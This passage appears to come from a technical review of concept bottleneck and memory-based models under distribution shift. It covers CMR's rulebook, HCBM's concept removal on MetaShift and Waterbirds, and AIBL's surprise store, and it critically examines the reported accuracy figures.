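Unlike CEM, CMR has a rulebook that can limit the errors caused by a shift in the data. If every rule gives the same label for a list of concept values, the selector cannot change that label, however strange the photograph. Neither apple rule accepts a square object, so once a person has corrected "square" to true, no shift can make CMR classify a cushion as an apple. Debot and colleagues claim that a verified property holds for any input the model receives in use, and with hard concepts this includes inputs from a different distribution.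 But the property applies to predicted concepts, so it does not prevent errors when the encoder fails to predict that the cushion is square.

In the version of CMR for digit sums, the selector took the concept predictions as input. If it receives only these, correcting all of them removes the effect of the shift, as in a plain bottleneck model.

PGCM should also recover once a person has corrected every concept separately, because the label depends only on the rounded concepts. Recovery is less certain when PGCM uses one correction to update other concepts. It then recalculates them from the remaining prototypes, whose weights still depend on how the encoder represents the unfamiliar image.

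Researchers could measure how much CMR depends on the selector here by taking pairs of clear and blurred photographs, correcting all the concepts in both, and counting how often the two labels differ. In a plain bottleneck model they would never differ, because it predicts the label from the concepts alone.

### Removing a misleading concept

Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, tested removing a known confounder from two bottleneck models that have no memory. In both, an existing network trained on images and text supplies the concept scores. One model multiplies each score by a fixed weight, and the other, called HCBM, uses a separate curve for each concept. Each class used about ten concepts.

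The data set, MetaShift, has five classes, including beds and cars. In one version, most beds in the training photographs have a cat nearby, while the test photographs show beds with dogs. After training, the researchers set the contribution of misleading concepts, such as "cat", to zero. The table gives percentage accuracy on the test photographs.

| Test | Linear model, before | Linear model, after | HCBM, before | HCBM, after |
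|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over six such shifts | 85.0 | 78.1 | 84.8 | 83.1 |
| From cats to dogs, all classes | 90.6 | 76.4 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
| From cats to dogs, beds only | 78 | 0 | 87 | 82 |

Removing the misleading "cat" concept did not improve the average accuracy of either model. Bénard and colleagues conclude that the linear model had relied entirely on the cat to recognise beds. That is hard to reconcile with the fact that, before the removal, it recognised 78% of beds in photographs with dogs. A simpler explanation is that the "cat" score is rarely zero, so it added to the total for "bed" in nearly every photograph. Without this contribution, the total for "bed" could no longer exceed the totals for the other classes.

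Their experiment on Waterbirds supports this explanation. The training photographs show land birds in front of land and waterbirds in front of water, while the test photographs include all four combinations. HCBM's overall accuracy was 70.4%. When the researchers removed the background concepts, it fell to 61.4%, because the model mistook most waterbirds for land birds. When they retrained HCBM with only the concepts that describe the bird, accuracy rose to 72.7%. Accuracy on waterbirds in front of land, the hardest group, rose from 34.9% to 41.3%.

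The results for the linear model on Waterbirds need some caution. After the removal, it reportedly got every bird in front of its usual background right and every other bird wrong. Bénard and colleagues call this a trivial predictor, but a model that always gave the same answer would be right about all the land birds or all the waterbirds, whatever the background. The figures instead fit a model whose answers always match the background, which is odd because the background concepts had been removed.

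These experiments suggest retesting the model after every deletion from its memory, even if the deleted item was clearly misleading. In CMR, making "water" irrelevant in every rule for waterbirds would not be enough, because the selector would still receive the background. Further training would not help unless the new data broke the link between background and species.

### Storing cases that resemble nothing in memory

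A memory could also keep unfamiliar inputs apart until there is more evidence about them. Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell (2026), in *AIBL*, describe rules for doing this. Their model predicts from stored cases, each of which contains an embedding, an action or label, and the observed outcome. With the default settings, it handles a new case as follows:

1. It computes the cosine similarity between the new case and the stored ones.
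2. If the highest similarity is at least 0.3, the case goes into the active store, which supplies the cases for predictions.
3. If it is lower, the case goes into a surprise store, which the model ignores when it makes predictions.
4. Each later input with a similarity of at least 0.3 to a surprise case adds one to that case's count. When the count reaches two, the case moves to the active store.

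The first five cases go straight into the active store, because otherwise every early case would count as a surprise. A third store holds cases that the model has not used for a long time. The model predicts only from stored cases with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the input. If there are none, it returns a default value, so its output, unlike a softmax's, can show that nothing fits.

Tasks with a fixed list of labels are an exception. If the active store already contains the new case's label, the case goes there however unusual it is. A blurred photograph of a known bird species would therefore not count as a surprise, though a bird of a new species would. This makes the surprise store of little use when the inputs change but the labels stay the same, which is the kind of shift that most threatens an ordinary classifier.

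The paper also describes step 1 in two ways. In one passage, the model compares the new case only with the active store, but in the algorithm, it compares the case with all the stores. Under the second version, a new case that resembled a surprise case would go straight into the active store, so recurring cases would hardly need step 4.

Poovendran and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation in which a better option appears partway through a series of choices. The full model reached 75.3% accuracy in this phase. Accuracy fell to 7.2% when surprise cases could never move to the active store, so the model must have compared new cases with the active store only. Without a surprise store, accuracy was 84.4%, about nine percentage points higher than with the full model, which ignored the new option until it had recurred. The surprise store did not raise accuracy in any of the three simulations.

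The model's memory is useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. After storing 2,000 documents on 16 topics, the model flagged 88.5% of 200 documents on four new topics, using a similarity threshold of 0.5. Poovendran and colleagues do not report how many documents on familiar topics it would have flagged by mistake. They report both figures for credit card payments, where the model flagged 78 of 100 frauds and only 2 of 4,900 normal payments. However, they used 20 known frauds to choose that threshold, and nobody has such examples of a shift that has not happened yet.

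The model also did well on a stream of electricity prices whose distribution changes over time. It predicted whether the price would rise or fall with 87.7% accuracy, against 86.0% for a simple statistical model that also updated continuously. But no input in this stream fell below the threshold for retrieval, so the model never used its surprise store. It adapted because it received the correct answer after every prediction and gave recent cases more weight.

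Storing cases did not help when the task depended on a hidden rule. In a simulated card game, the player must sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without notice. The model got 24.9% of the choices right, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy was already at chance level before the rule changed, so it never found the rule, rather than finding it and then failing to adapt.

The stored cases in AIBL are embeddings without concept names, so a user can see that a case is unusual but not in what respect. Adding concepts could make the cases easier to use. For an unknown seabird, the entry might read "white belly, hooked bill, red feet, no matching rule", and an expert could decide whether to correct a concept or add a rule. This would work only for differences the concepts can express. If fog made the photograph unusual and there were no concept for fog, the entry would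 list the encoder's uncertain predictions about the bird without mentioning the fog.
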